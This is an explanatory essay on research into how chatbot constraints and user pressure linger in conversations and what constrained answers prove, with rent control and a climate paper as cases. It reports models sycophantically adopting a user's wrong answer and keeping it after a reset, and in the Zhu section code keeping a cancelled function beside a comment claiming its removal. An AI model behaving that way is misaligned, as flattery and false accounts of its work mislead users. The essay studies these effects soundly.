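*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and the researchers sent reminders that the friend couldn't see. After every four messages, four judging models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

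| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full instruction again, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the full instruction helped more than a brief reminder to stay in character, but its effect wore off quickly. From one rating to the next, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points when the researchers had just repeated the instruction and fell by an average of 5.2 points when they hadn't. The program deleted each reminder after one reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the chat. Sending reminders only after the score had dropped worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

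Another model wrote the specific corrections by comparing the student's recent behaviour with the first rating and describing what was missing. That model saw the same scores that the researchers used to measure success, so some of its advantage may come from coaching the student to do well on those scores. Some of the decline could also be natural, since a student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again.

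When Li and colleagues repeated the system prompt more often, the model followed it better, especially late in the conversation, but became less accurate on a test of general knowledge.

A reminder can also restore the default behaviour rather than a constraint. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens after the coding sessions, and nearly all the models then sounded like standard assistants again. However, the reminder included a statement that the models had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly answers a question about their favourite programming language. Ding and colleagues also found that an unrelated exchange with the same structure restored compliance with other strict formats just as well.

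For the tenants' lawyer, repeating the instruction should strengthen its effect on the next few replies, but the hour of conversation since it was first given stays in the context and still influences them. A correction that names the problem would probably work better, such as "You've started weighing landlords' costs; argue only from the tenants' side." If that isn't enough, the user can open a new conversation and put the constraint and the question in the same message, so that no earlier turns influence the answer.

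## What remains after a constraint is lifted

A user who no longer wants the chatbot to answer as the tenants' lawyer can open a new conversation, which usually brings back the default answer, or write "ignore that" in the old one. Writing "ignore that" leaves the earlier text in the context, which may include an hour of arguments for tenants, so those two words have to counteract whatever influence the constraint still has.

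In the invented example, if the remaining text still divides the odds by 4 after the user withdraws the constraint, the mainstream answer has a probability of 50% instead of its default 80%. If the default were 99%, the same factor would lower it only to 96%. A user who tried "ignore that" only on questions with firm defaults would think it worked almost perfectly.

Withdrawing a constraint can also overcorrect. The price-theory constraint multiplied the odds that the chatbot opposes rent control by 4, to 16 to 1, so withdrawing it should divide them by 4, back to 4 to 1. If the withdrawal divides them by 8 instead, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, and the chatbot opposes rent control less often than if the user had never mentioned price theory.

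### Taking back a claim

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured how much a user's pressure still affects a model's answers after it is lifted, using questions with known answers. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects. For each question, a scripted user argued for a particular wrong answer over several exchanges, moving from a mild suggestion to firm insistence. The user then withdrew the claim or asked the model to disregard it.

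In one conversation, the model correctly answered that toads are technically frogs, but switched to the user's answer when the user insisted that they are different species. When the user then asked it to ignore the objection and answer "from factual knowledge only", it repeated the user's answer.

The measure of residue is a subtraction:

residue = probability of the wrong answer after the reset − its probability in a clean conversation

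The second term is needed because some wrong answers are tempting even when nobody argues for them. Shnaidman calls the result "sycophancy hysteresis", borrowing a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause. These are the average probabilities of the wrong answer for four of the models:

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Under pressure | After reset | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.499 |
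| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 |

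Converting these averages to odds shows roughly how much of the pressure's effect the reset undid. The pressure multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by a little over 100 for both Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA and Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro. After the reset, the odds were still about 1.1 times their original level for Qwen and about 30 times for Mistral. In all four models, the remaining effect was larger on the harder benchmark, perhaps because the models had less relevant knowledge to counter the user's claim.

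Shnaidman then compared ways of restoring the clean behaviour across all 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Step taken after the pressure | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system instruction warns about the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The model has to check its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
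| A factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The program deletes the pressure from the context | 14 |

The contrast is real but smaller than the counts suggest. To count as restored, a combination had to pass five tests, including a residue of at most 0.025 and an accuracy no more than one percentage point below the clean level. Qwen2.5-14B failed on TruthfulQA with a residue of 0.037, which few users would notice. The perfect score for deletion is also nearly guaranteed, since deleting the pressure leaves a context almost identical to the clean one.

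In five combinations with a large residue, deleting the most insistent turn lowered the average residue from 0.46 to 0.41, and deleting the moderately insistent turn as well lowered it to 0.28. It reached zero only when every trace of the pressure was removed. Even the early, mild part of the exchange could therefore keep considerable influence after an explicit reset.

Adding trusted evidence for the right answer to the context, without deleting anything, raised average accuracy after the reset from 0.368 to 0.929. It also reduced the share of questions on which the models preferred the user's wrong answer from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, Shnaidman built this evidence from the benchmarks' reference answers, so the context more or less contained the solution. The same method can't be used for a topic like rent control, which has no answer key.

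A neutral conversation of similar length left no residue, which rules out length as the cause. Text that only mentioned the wrong answer left a residue of 0.05 to 0.17, compared with 0.30 when a user had argued for it. But the conversations also contained the model's own replies, many of which gave in to the user, so the experiment can't separate their influence from that of the user's messages. The tenants' lawyer instruction also differs from a user's argument. It assigns a role and contains no claim that rent control is a good idea, so a model has less reason to treat it as evidence.

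### Cancelling an instruction

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, studied what happens when a user withdraws an instruction. A scripted user gave the model a programming task with two, five or eight extra requirements, each to include an empty function with a particular name. The user later cancelled one of them, and a program checked whether the model's code still contained the cancelled function. Sometimes it did, beside a comment saying that the model had removed the function as requested.

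In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, how often this relapse occurred depended heavily on the number of requirements. When unrelated turns came before the cancellation, the rate was 0.011 with two requirements, 0.238 with five and 0.403 with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 attempts respectively.

Zhu's scripts contained only the user's messages, followed by a single reply from the model. The model had never written a function under the cancelled rule, so the text of the instruction was enough to cause a relapse. Relapses may have increased with the number of requirements simply because a small model lost track of which one the user had cancelled. With eight requirements, seven nearly identical ones remained in force. Someone who withdraws a single role is closer to the case with two requirements, where relapse was rare.

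The relapse rate was 0.233 immediately after the cancellation and did not change detectably over the turns Zhu tested, up to eight. Changing the subject for a while is therefore not a dependable way to get rid of residue.

The wording of the withdrawal mattered more. In a separate comparison, adding a one-sentence note that recorded the cancellation reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%. With an irrelevant note of about the same length, relapse was 14.0%, so the reduction came from the note's content. A note that gave the model a positive replacement for the cancelled rule reduced relapse further, to 4.7%. If the same holds for roles, "Now answer as a neutral adviser to the city" should work better than "Stop being a lawyer".

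Relapse disappeared when Zhu's software replaced the whole conversation with a single list of the requirements still in force. This is like opening a new chat and typing in only the instructions that still apply. However, the share of replies containing code that the checker couldn't read rose from 0.2% to 6.0%.

### Why a correction leaves the original in place

A language model doesn't revise the activations of earlier tokens. If a user cancels an instruction in the twentieth turn, the cancellation affects only what the model computes from then on. The activations for the first turn stay as they were, and the model can still use them when it processes later tokens.

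*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) examined this with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into an interpretation that turns out to be wrong. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" seems to be about a man hunting a deer, until "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. If the abandoned interpretation still influences the model, it should be more likely to treat "the baby" as the object when the next sentence begins "While the nurse washed the baby".

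All 22 models in the main test showed this effect, which was on average 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer. Ding then replaced the activations for "the deer" with those from a version that has a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. This left about 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the activations for the rest of the sentence, where the model had already processed the correct structure, left the effect intact on average. When processing later text, the models were evidently still using the abandoned interpretation they had formed at "the deer".

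Ding found a similar persistence with explicit corrections. The models read statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were about 2 to 10 times higher (converted from the paper's logarithms) than when Thursday had been the day of some other event, though "Monday" could still be far more likely. In six of the nine, the old value influenced the answer indirectly, through the tokens that came after it, including the correction. Correcting a statement therefore removes less of its influence than deleting it.

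### The replies that stay behind

The instruction may be only a small part of what remains. A long conversation with the tenants' lawyer contains far more text from the chatbot than from the user, and a model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this effect by changing a single word. The experiment used pairs of yes-or-no questions on the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" into the context as the model's answer to the first question, then measured the odds of a "yes" to the second:

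coupling = log odds of "yes" after an earlier "Yes" − log odds of "yes" after an earlier "No"

A positive value means the first answer pulled the second toward itself. Across 22 open models and 3,600 pairs, the first answer shifted the second, although for some pairs it pushed it away. In every model, removing one direction in the activations, shared by all the topics, left at most 17% of the effect. So the models seem to have a general mechanism that links their answers, rather than a separate association for each pair of questions.

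The models answered as a random adult in an opinion survey, and some questions were matters of opinion, such as whether most politicians are honest. But nobody withdrew the first answer, so the study shows that a reply can influence later ones but doesn't test how well withdrawing it would undo that influence.

The same problem occurs in real conversations. In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a user received code for one method of analysing data and then asked for a different method, but the new code kept a setting from the old one. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and found errors of this general kind in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In the most common type, the model kept the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or added new details.

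Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies. None of the 96 errors they retested came back. The test's design partly guaranteed this result, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its context. Some of the errors might also have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. Still, the result shows that a long context alone didn't produce them.

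*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) generalizes this, claiming that on average a model is less likely to answer correctly when it reads the user's messages with its own earlier replies than when it reads the user's messages alone. This probably holds when the user reveals or corrects a task bit by bit, but it doesn't hold for conversations in general, since Huang and colleagues found that removing all the model's replies slightly lowered the quality of its answers. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full text.

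#### When the instruction goes but the replies stay

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a software fault, the system prompt included the description of Paul only on the first turn. From the second turn on, the model could learn about Paul only from the conversation so far. One day it answered a greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else.

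Fraile Navarro recreated the fault under controlled conditions. The model continued as Paul in all 20 sessions where the last turn before the description disappeared was a rich exchange with a person who treated it as Paul. When that turn was a single automated status check, the model failed in some way in all 10 sessions, and in eight of them it visibly treated Paul as someone else. It resumed the role every time the description was restored. So replies given in a role can sustain that role after the instruction is gone, but only if enough of the role is present in them.

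Some of the failures may have been confusion, because the missing text had also explained the status checks and the chat channel. The role could also survive only in how the model talked. Some sessions returned to normal conversation after the user objected, but when the user asked who was speaking, the model identified itself primarily as Claude in 17 of 18 sessions. A chatbot may also keep sounding like a tenants' lawyer after its verdict has returned to the default, so tone is a poor guide to how much of a constraint remains.

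### When a withdrawal changes too much

After a user withdraws one reason for an answer, another reason may still support it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models take this into account. In the paper's simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model picks B. The user then withdraws the priority, but B is still the right choice if B also has the highest score.

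All ten open models got the first choice right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same, so they often dropped the conclusion along with one of the reasons for it. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, adding 8.6 percentage points.

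Models were also less accurate on two sets of logic problems when the answer should stay the same. But in a task that involved tracking events in a story, models that answered without reasoning had slightly more trouble when the answer should change.

This kind of error could make the price-theory withdrawal overshoot. A model that opposed rent control under that constraint would usually oppose it by default too, for partly different reasons. "Forget price theory" removes one line of argument, but a model could respond as if the user wanted a different conclusion. Repeating the withdrawal might reduce residue but make overshooting worse, so the two problems need different remedies.

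### Do opinions leave a residue too?

Most of these tests concern facts, code and language, and none had a chatbot argue for a policy and then told it to drop the role. That some of the role's effect remains in the rent control example is therefore an inference. One experiment on a political opinion comes close to testing it directly.

In *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated, that it should not base its answers on the essay, and that it should give its "true perceptions" of Putin. It rated him on four questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia.

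In the second study, which had 150 conversations for each combination, some prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay and others told it that it could choose, while hinting at which essay would be more useful. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.00 |
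| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The essays GPT-4o was ordered to write are the closer match to a constraint. Its ratings moved toward whichever side it had just argued, even though the prompt had told it to disregard the essay. The standard deviations show that the shift was consistent, but it may not have been large. GPT-4o's ratings varied little within each group, so a modest move on the seven-point scale could produce these numbers without changing a negative verdict to a positive one. The study also covers only one topic and one model, which is now old.

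Lehr and colleagues interpret the larger shift under apparent choice as something like a human need for consistency, or even a rudimentary self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study in three ways, sometimes supplying a finished essay in the user's message instead of having the model write one. The ratings still shifted toward the essay, so a one-sided text in the context is enough to explain the basic effect without appealing to a self. This doesn't explain why offering a choice enlarged the effect, though Cummins and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt often have unexpected effects.

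Authorship may still affect how much weight a text gets. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), eight models judged moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The researchers then inserted a different position into the prompt and attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI. The models were generally more influenced by a position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement, even though they had never given it. If that carries over to policy questions, an hour of the chatbot's own arguments for tenants would influence its later answers more than the same arguments in a leaflet the user had pasted in.

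## What a constrained answer proves about the question

When a chatbot gives an unpopular answer under a strict instruction, such as to use only logic or a single method, and a mainstream answer without it, some users conclude that the unpopular answer is the true one. They believe the evidence supports that answer and the default answer is just conformity.

A similar argument reached a large audience in 2025. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's model Grok 3 as its first author and attributes global warming mainly to natural causes. An AFP story in Tuoi Tre News (2025) described work of this kind as "marketed as neutral and scrupulously logical", and a blog post promoting the paper drew more than a million views.

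### What the constraint took away

A restriction makes an answer more reliable if it removes something that was distorting the answer. "Don't soften your conclusion to avoid giving offence" at least aims at a bias, whereas "Ignore studies of other cities" removes evidence. Many instructions do both. "Don't appeal to expert opinion" prevents the model from citing authority in place of an argument, but it also excludes evidence. Economists' views on rent control, for example, are evidence because economists have read studies that the reply may never mention.

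A chatbot told to "use only logic" still needs facts. Logic determines what follows from a set of premises, but it can't establish how landlords respond to a cap on rents. The model has to take such facts from the user's message or from the same training that produced its default answer. The instruction's main effect is probably to remove qualifications, which makes it harder to see which facts the answer relies on.

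Users often supply the conclusion along with the question. Suppose someone writes, "Rent control is a price ceiling, price ceilings cause shortages, and shortages hurt tenants. Going by logic alone, should our city adopt it?" The model answers "no", which is correct given those premises. But a person who had never heard of rent control could give the same answer after reading the message. The model has only checked the user's deduction, so its answer doesn't support the claim that this particular ceiling would cause a shortage.

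### Would the model have argued the other side?

A verdict is evidence for X only if the model was more likely to give it when X is true than when X is false. The user should multiply the odds of X by the ratio of those two probabilities.

In an invented example, a chatbot restricted to price theory opposes rent control in 95% of conversations about cities where the policy would do harm, and in 90% of conversations about cities where it would do good. The ratio of these rates is about 1.06, so a user who was 50% confident that rent control would harm a city should move to 51% after the chatbot opposes it. If the rates were instead 90% and 30%, the ratio would be 3, and the user should move to 75%. The two chatbots might write equally confident replies, but they differ in how they answer about other cities, which the user hasn't seen.

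The ratio is close to 1 for a request to argue a given side. When Pradhan and colleagues assigned six models a side, all six argued either side almost perfectly. A constraint such as "use only price theory" doesn't name a side, so the facts can have more influence on the answer. But if the opposite constraint produces an equally fluent case for the opposite answer, the user can't tell from fluency which answer is right.

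A constrained answer can still supply useful arguments to check, but the chatbot's support for a position is almost no evidence that the position is right. A valid proof is valid even if the model would have tried to prove the opposite on request. Similarly, a chatbot playing a tenants' lawyer may cite a study that the user can look up and judge on its merits.

### Reasons to suspect the default

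If a model gives answer X under a constraint and a different answer without it, that doesn't show that its default answer is conformist. In a fresh conversation, the model had no X to abandon. More importantly, X should disappear with the constraint whether the default gives way to social pressure or takes in evidence that the constraint had shut out. The user needs a separate reason to think the default is bending to pressure.

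In a 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson starts from Winston in Orwell's *1984*, whom the state breaks until he sincerely believes that 2+2=5. Hanson argues that in societies with forbidden opinions, most people cope by avoiding the forbidden subjects, while people whose work requires thinking about them can cope by privately believing something other than what they say. In his view, the worst position is having to give detailed opinions on many subjects to authorities who punish certain conclusions and also insist on coherence, because this requires self-deception.

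Hanson thinks language models are in that position. He argues that they face strong pressure to adopt "elite consensus beliefs", know far more facts that undermine those beliefs than any one person does, and find it harder than people do to think one thing and say another. He mainly worries that this may be bad for the models. But if he is right about the pressure, it also matters to users, because a default answer that would be the same whatever the facts were has a ratio of 1, just like the assigned argument.

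He gives no example of models endorsing a consensus belief that conflicts with what they have learned. One Overcoming Bias commenter asks for a case as illogical as 2+2=5, and another points out that the argument assumes elite beliefs conflict with the available evidence. A commenter replies more directly that the pressure is "currently modest, and declining", saying that early models deferred heavily to mainstream medical opinion, while recent ones are more open to advice from practitioners of functional medicine, an alternative approach. The commenter also expects companies to limit this pressure, since making a model dumber on one topic makes it dumber on others where they need it to be smart.

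This is one person's impression, and it could have another cause. A model's answers may have become more favorable to functional medicine because the model tends to agree with the users who ask about it, in which case pressure to please users has replaced pressure to follow the consensus.

The experiments on standing positions bear on Hanson's claim about thought and speech. A probe could detect which side Ministral had picked in a forced choice even while its replies followed the user's opinion. This counts against the idea that models can't represent one position and write another. But it also means that a reply can depart from the position a model would otherwise take, as a suspicious user fears, although here the pressure came from the user, not an elite.

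### Reasons to trust it

In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) describes the same tendency as a benefit. He uses "consensus" to mean whatever a model's data and later training make most likely for a given prompt, which "isn't a vote of experts". He finds that this usually produces scientifically accurate answers on climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified crops, and that users have to work to get anything else. With a search engine, they only have to scroll down far enough to find a sceptical blog.

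Hausfather's best evidence is Grok. Its developers have tried to push its answers toward their own views, yet he finds it surprisingly consistent on these scientific questions. If company pressure were the main source of mainstream answers, Grok should be the exception. But Grok was trained on much the same text as its rivals, so its answers show only that a model can reach the mainstream position without its owner wanting it to, not that the text is right. Hausfather's examples are also subjects on which nearly all specialists agree, and his case provides little evidence about rent control.

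In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews calls language models a "converging" technology that gives people a more similar picture of the world, whereas social media gives each person a different one. He describes users on X asking Grok about a video of a US immigration agent fatally shooting a driver, Renee Good. Grok answered that Good had not been trying to run the agent over, even though many in its audience supported him. Matthews reports that other companies' models gave similar answers.

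The philosopher Dan Williams goes further and argues that chatbots return influence to experts. He calls this "technocratising" in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes his argument that companies want to sell expert-level intelligence, which "cuts against" building chatbots that mislead people or push an ideology. False information could also bring lawsuits and damage a company's reputation. The news site Hvylya also reports his point that chatbots can answer each person's particular doubts patiently and without condescension.

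One of Hanson's commenters also mentions brand and liability, but as the reason not to trust the answers. Both can be right, because companies get into trouble for different kinds of answers. A company can be sued if its chatbot gives a false answer, such as recommending a lethal dose of a drug, so it has a reason to make the chatbot accurate. But taking an unpopular side on a moral question can bring bad press whether or not the answer is sound, which gives the company a reason to keep such answers bland.

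Hvylya quotes Williams calling expert opinion "often biased and wrong" and reports his worry that chatbots could make society's views less diverse. Roper objects that models don't always represent expert consensus accurately and that their training data includes the prejudices found on social media.

In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch raises a different objection to a *Financial Times* analysis, which found that chatbots would nudge people toward moderate, expert-aligned views. The analysis used language models to play the users and assumed that each one moved 20% of the way toward the chatbot's answer. Rosen-Birch argues that nothing in the cited research justifies the 20%, and that the analysis ignores sycophancy, which Matthews also names as his main doubt. Rosen-Birch's objection concerns the effect on public opinion, though, and a chatbot's default answer could be accurate even if many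 users talked the chatbot out of it.

### When expert agreement is good evidence

Anyone who trusts a chatbot's default answer because it follows the experts assumes both that it does follow them and that they are right. In economics, these assumptions tend to fail on the same questions. Gürdal and Torul found the worst match with expert opinion on questions that divide economists, which are also the questions where the majority view is the least reliable guide.

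Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose ten specialists each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and all ten say "no". If they reached that view separately, each answer multiplies the odds that "no" is correct by 1.5, so ten answers raise even odds to about 58 to 1, or 98%. If all ten took it from the same textbook, they count as one specialist, and the probability is 60%. Real experts fall in between, since they share textbooks but also test one another's claims.

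Agreement is therefore most informative when specialists have worked from different data, when events regularly expose their mistakes, and when they can disagree openly without losing their jobs. Matthews describes American television news in the 1960s, where dissent was punished. The three networks relied on official sources and broadly agreed with one another. In 1961, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Matthews calls the result a "limited and slanted consensus", and a viewer who checked one network against the other two would have learned little from their agreement.

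A single expert's confidence is much weaker evidence than a field's agreement. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, recalls the French scientist Didier Raoult, who promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for Covid-19 and often suggested that his status was enough to dismiss criticism. A chatbot that sided with most specialists against Raoult would have been conforming with good reason.

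Expertise also covers only part of many questions. A chatbot might base its default "no" to "Should cities have rent control?" on economists' predictions. The economists' expertise supports those predictions, but not the value judgement in "should".

### Several chatbots are not several witnesses

Models from rival companies often give the same answers, so asking two more chatbots is a weaker check than it seems. How much weaker depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

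Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a probability for each question. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose outcomes might have been in the models' training data made almost no difference.

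The 0.77 correlation overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so errors correlate even between forecasters who have nothing in common. If two people each picked a random probability between 0 and 100% for every question, and half the questions resolved as "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. So 0.77 is not by itself a sign of shared misconceptions, and Spiro's comparison with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters is valid only if those figures define error correlation the same way.

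Despite this objection, averaging the three models' forecasts still helps little. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of their error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were unrelated. By the standard formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). Some of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the future, which extra forecasts can't remove.

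Spiro's better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models erred in the same direction, giving "yes" too high a probability by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. They overestimated most on technology questions, by 25 points. Human forecasters had also overestimated most on technology before ChatGPT existed, and the models' pattern of bias across five topics closely resembled theirs. Five topics are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that the models learned some of their mistakes from people. If so, a chatbot that agrees with a widespread belief may be repeating it without adding evidence that it is true.

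Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of the shared outcome because researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same one 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, although nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 15. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same kind of agreement in much larger collections of models. It was stronger between more accurate models, so their answers may be less independent as evidence.

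Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. Accurate models get few questions wrong, and those few would include any with a mistaken answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions and shared training data as possible causes of the confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models had in common. The sample was only 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong.

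Agreement between chatbots is still some evidence that an answer is right, since they also agree on easy questions, and most of those answers are right. But a second and third chatbot add much less evidence than a second and third person would. Likewise, if three chatbots restricted to price theory all oppose rent control, the user has mostly learned how that restriction affects chatbots' answers.

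### A constraint that exposes a gap

Suppose a user asks how much damage climate change will do by 2100, and the chatbot summarizes the published studies. The user then adds, "Use only studies based on emissions scenarios that researchers still consider plausible." The new estimate would probably be lower.

The difference points to a weakness in the first answer. Cohler and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Burgess and others that describes the most extreme emissions scenarios in climate research, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, as "now widely considered implausible". Burgess and colleagues also report that these scenarios make up about half of all scenario mentions in the impacts sections of recent reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. A study can be correct about what would happen under such emissions without predicting that those emissions will occur. An argument that goes from "studies project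 severe damage" to "expect severe damage" leaves out the probability of the scenario.

The constraint removed evidence here, but that evidence concerned a future that researchers consider unlikely. Lifting the constraint brings those studies back without making their scenario more probable, so the objection still stands. The objection is limited, though, because counting mentions doesn't show how far the IPCC's conclusions depend on the extreme scenarios, which remain useful for studying worst cases. The objection also affects estimates of future damage, not whether people are causing the warming.

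### A constraint that hides the counter-evidence

Cohler and colleagues go wrong on that question in the same paper that contains the sound quotation. They use only "unadjusted" temperature records and rely heavily on studies by a small group of critics, including their co-author Willie Soon.

As the paper acknowledges, scientists adjust temperature records to correct for things like faulty stations and the growth of cities around them. Using only "unadjusted" records therefore ignores what is known about the thermometers' errors, even though the word sounds like a safeguard against bias. One of the paper's preferred records covers only the United States and begins in 2005, too short a period to separate a trend reliably from year-to-year variation. The paper also uses a satellite record that covers the whole world from 1979 and shows warming of 0.13°C per decade.

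Its argument about carbon dioxide is a clearer example, because the paper's own numbers refute it. Cohler and colleagues argue that people can't be responsible for the long rise in concentration, because human emissions are only 4% of the carbon that enters and leaves the air each year and a molecule of CO₂ stays there for about four years. Both figures could be correct without supporting that conclusion. By the paper's count, people emitted about 9.3 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020, and the amount in the air rose by 2 parts per million, which is about 4.3 billion tonnes. The other 5 billion tonnes must have gone into the oceans and the land, so nature took up more carbon than it released and can't have been the source of the increase. The four-year figure measures how soon a molecule changes places with one from the sea or a plant, which doesn't change the total in the air.

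A user who read only the constrained argument would see the large natural flows but not the balance between them. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* gives other reasons to doubt the paper. The journal accepted it in 12 days, and the journal's publisher opposes mainstream climate science. Those facts justify suspicion, but the carbon balance shows where the reasoning fails.

Grok didn't reach the conclusion on its own either. According to Science Feedback, Grok generated most of the text and the human authors edited it. Hausfather observed that Grok gives mainstream answers about climate change by default. This suggests that the unusual conclusion came from the restrictions and the people who chose them, although his observation wasn't a controlled comparison.

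## How a user can test an answer for framing effects

Anyone with a chatbot account can run a controlled comparison, because the user decides what goes into each new conversation. Most claims about how chatbots lean are based on weaker evidence, such as a screenshot of a single exchange. Nogueira and colleagues write that such anecdotes "are suggestive, but they are not measurements". Two replies to the same request can differ by chance, so to learn what a constraint did, a user has to repeat the question and change one thing at a time.

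### Before the first question

The user should first turn off memory and custom instructions, or open a temporary chat that ignores both. Stored details can affect political answers even if the user says nothing about politics. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the November 2026 US midterms. They asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being shown which ones had used memory.

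In these preliminary results, the ratings of an answer with memory and an answer without memory differed by about 0.1 points more, on average, than the ratings of two answers without memory. Memory also moved answers slightly toward the user's party. The average effect was small, but answers sometimes differed a lot. One Democrat who asked about Michigan's Senate race got an answer rated 0 with memory off and −3 with it on. Asking twice in the same setting is useful in any test because it shows how much answers differ when nothing has changed.

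Even with memory off, models often still have access to the user's full name, general location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. The test therefore measures the default answer for that user, which may differ a little from someone else's.

The user should also turn off web search, which adds different pages to the context each time. They should record the model's name and settings, and alternate between versions of the question instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise, an update to the model halfway through could look like an effect of the constraint.

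The question should be neutral and shouldn't demand a verdict, because that demand is a constraint too. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a test in which researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. They told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. But when 160 ChatGPT users asked for voting advice without that instruction, judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. The instruction probably explains much of the difference, although the first test also used the developers' interface, which OpenAI says doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

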